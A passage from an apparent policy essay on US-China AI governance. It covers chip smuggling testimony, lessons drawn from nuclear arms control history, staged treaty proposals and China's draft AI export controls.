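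Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The testimony is credible because Nvidia has good sales records and little commercial reason to admit that its chips are being smuggled, but it does not help to narrow the estimates.

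All this evidence comes from controls that China opposes. Chinese officials have no reason to help the United States stop the trade, but a treaty would oblige them to search for unregistered chips at home. Leakage might fall considerably under a joint agreement. Chinese officials would still have to find the chips already in the country, and American officials would have to decide whether to believe China's count.

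### Why agreement took so long for nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, which its representative Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and carried out all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat this failure as a warning. One concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Others also cite growing Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

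The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. According to one work in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. If that is right, the United States and China may not agree on AI until they share a view of what both would lose without a treaty.

From Beijing, Belfield's proposed agency looks uncomfortably like the Baruch Plan, because a group of American allies would decide who could buy the best chips while its members kept their lead. MIRI's proposed treaty is fairer to China because it would give China equal power from the beginning. But the United States would lose its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so the treaty would be harder to win support for in Washington.

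Even after the main governments wanted nuclear controls, they took decades to build them. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech, and at first applied safeguards only to research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the agency agreed its standard terms for inspections soon afterwards, and the Additional Protocol followed a quarter of a century later. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. AI controls would probably develop in the same way, but governments would have less time. If a given ability becomes three times cheaper to train each year, matching today's largest training run would cost almost nothing by the end of an eleven-year treaty negotiation.

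Hatz finds that scholars often use the nuclear comparison for purposes that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. It gives them terms for describing rivalry and examples of what went wrong, and it makes radical ideas more acceptable to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, for instance, leading figures seriously considered proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Hatz adds that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to study the comparison, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs stronger evidence that the inspections would work.

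Some of the works describe risks in waiting. One notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, and argues that rivals would stay close behind any secret AI project, leaving little time for safety research. Another uses a model of technology races to show that races between closely matched competitors can be especially dangerous. It also finds that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The United States and China are fairly closely matched, with Chinese open-weight models about three months behind.

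### What the United States and China could build on

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready for their treaty, and suggest approaching it in stages. The two countries would first set up secure lines of communication and declare some of their data centres. They would warn each other before very large training runs and test inspection methods together. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps. The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came, because each side would learn more about what the other was doing and how well the inspection methods worked.

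The United States and China have made at least one joint commitment about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology, and that November President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment did not provide for inspections, and it would be very hard to check from outside.

China has since begun to build its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list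 takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft's rules on open-weight models matter most for a joint agreement. They exempt technology that is already public and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. The Chinese government might therefore gain a say over the publication of future models, though not over copies already downloaded. It could use that power to keep its best models from competitors, or to hold back a dangerous one in return for a similar American promise, but the draft does not commit it to either.
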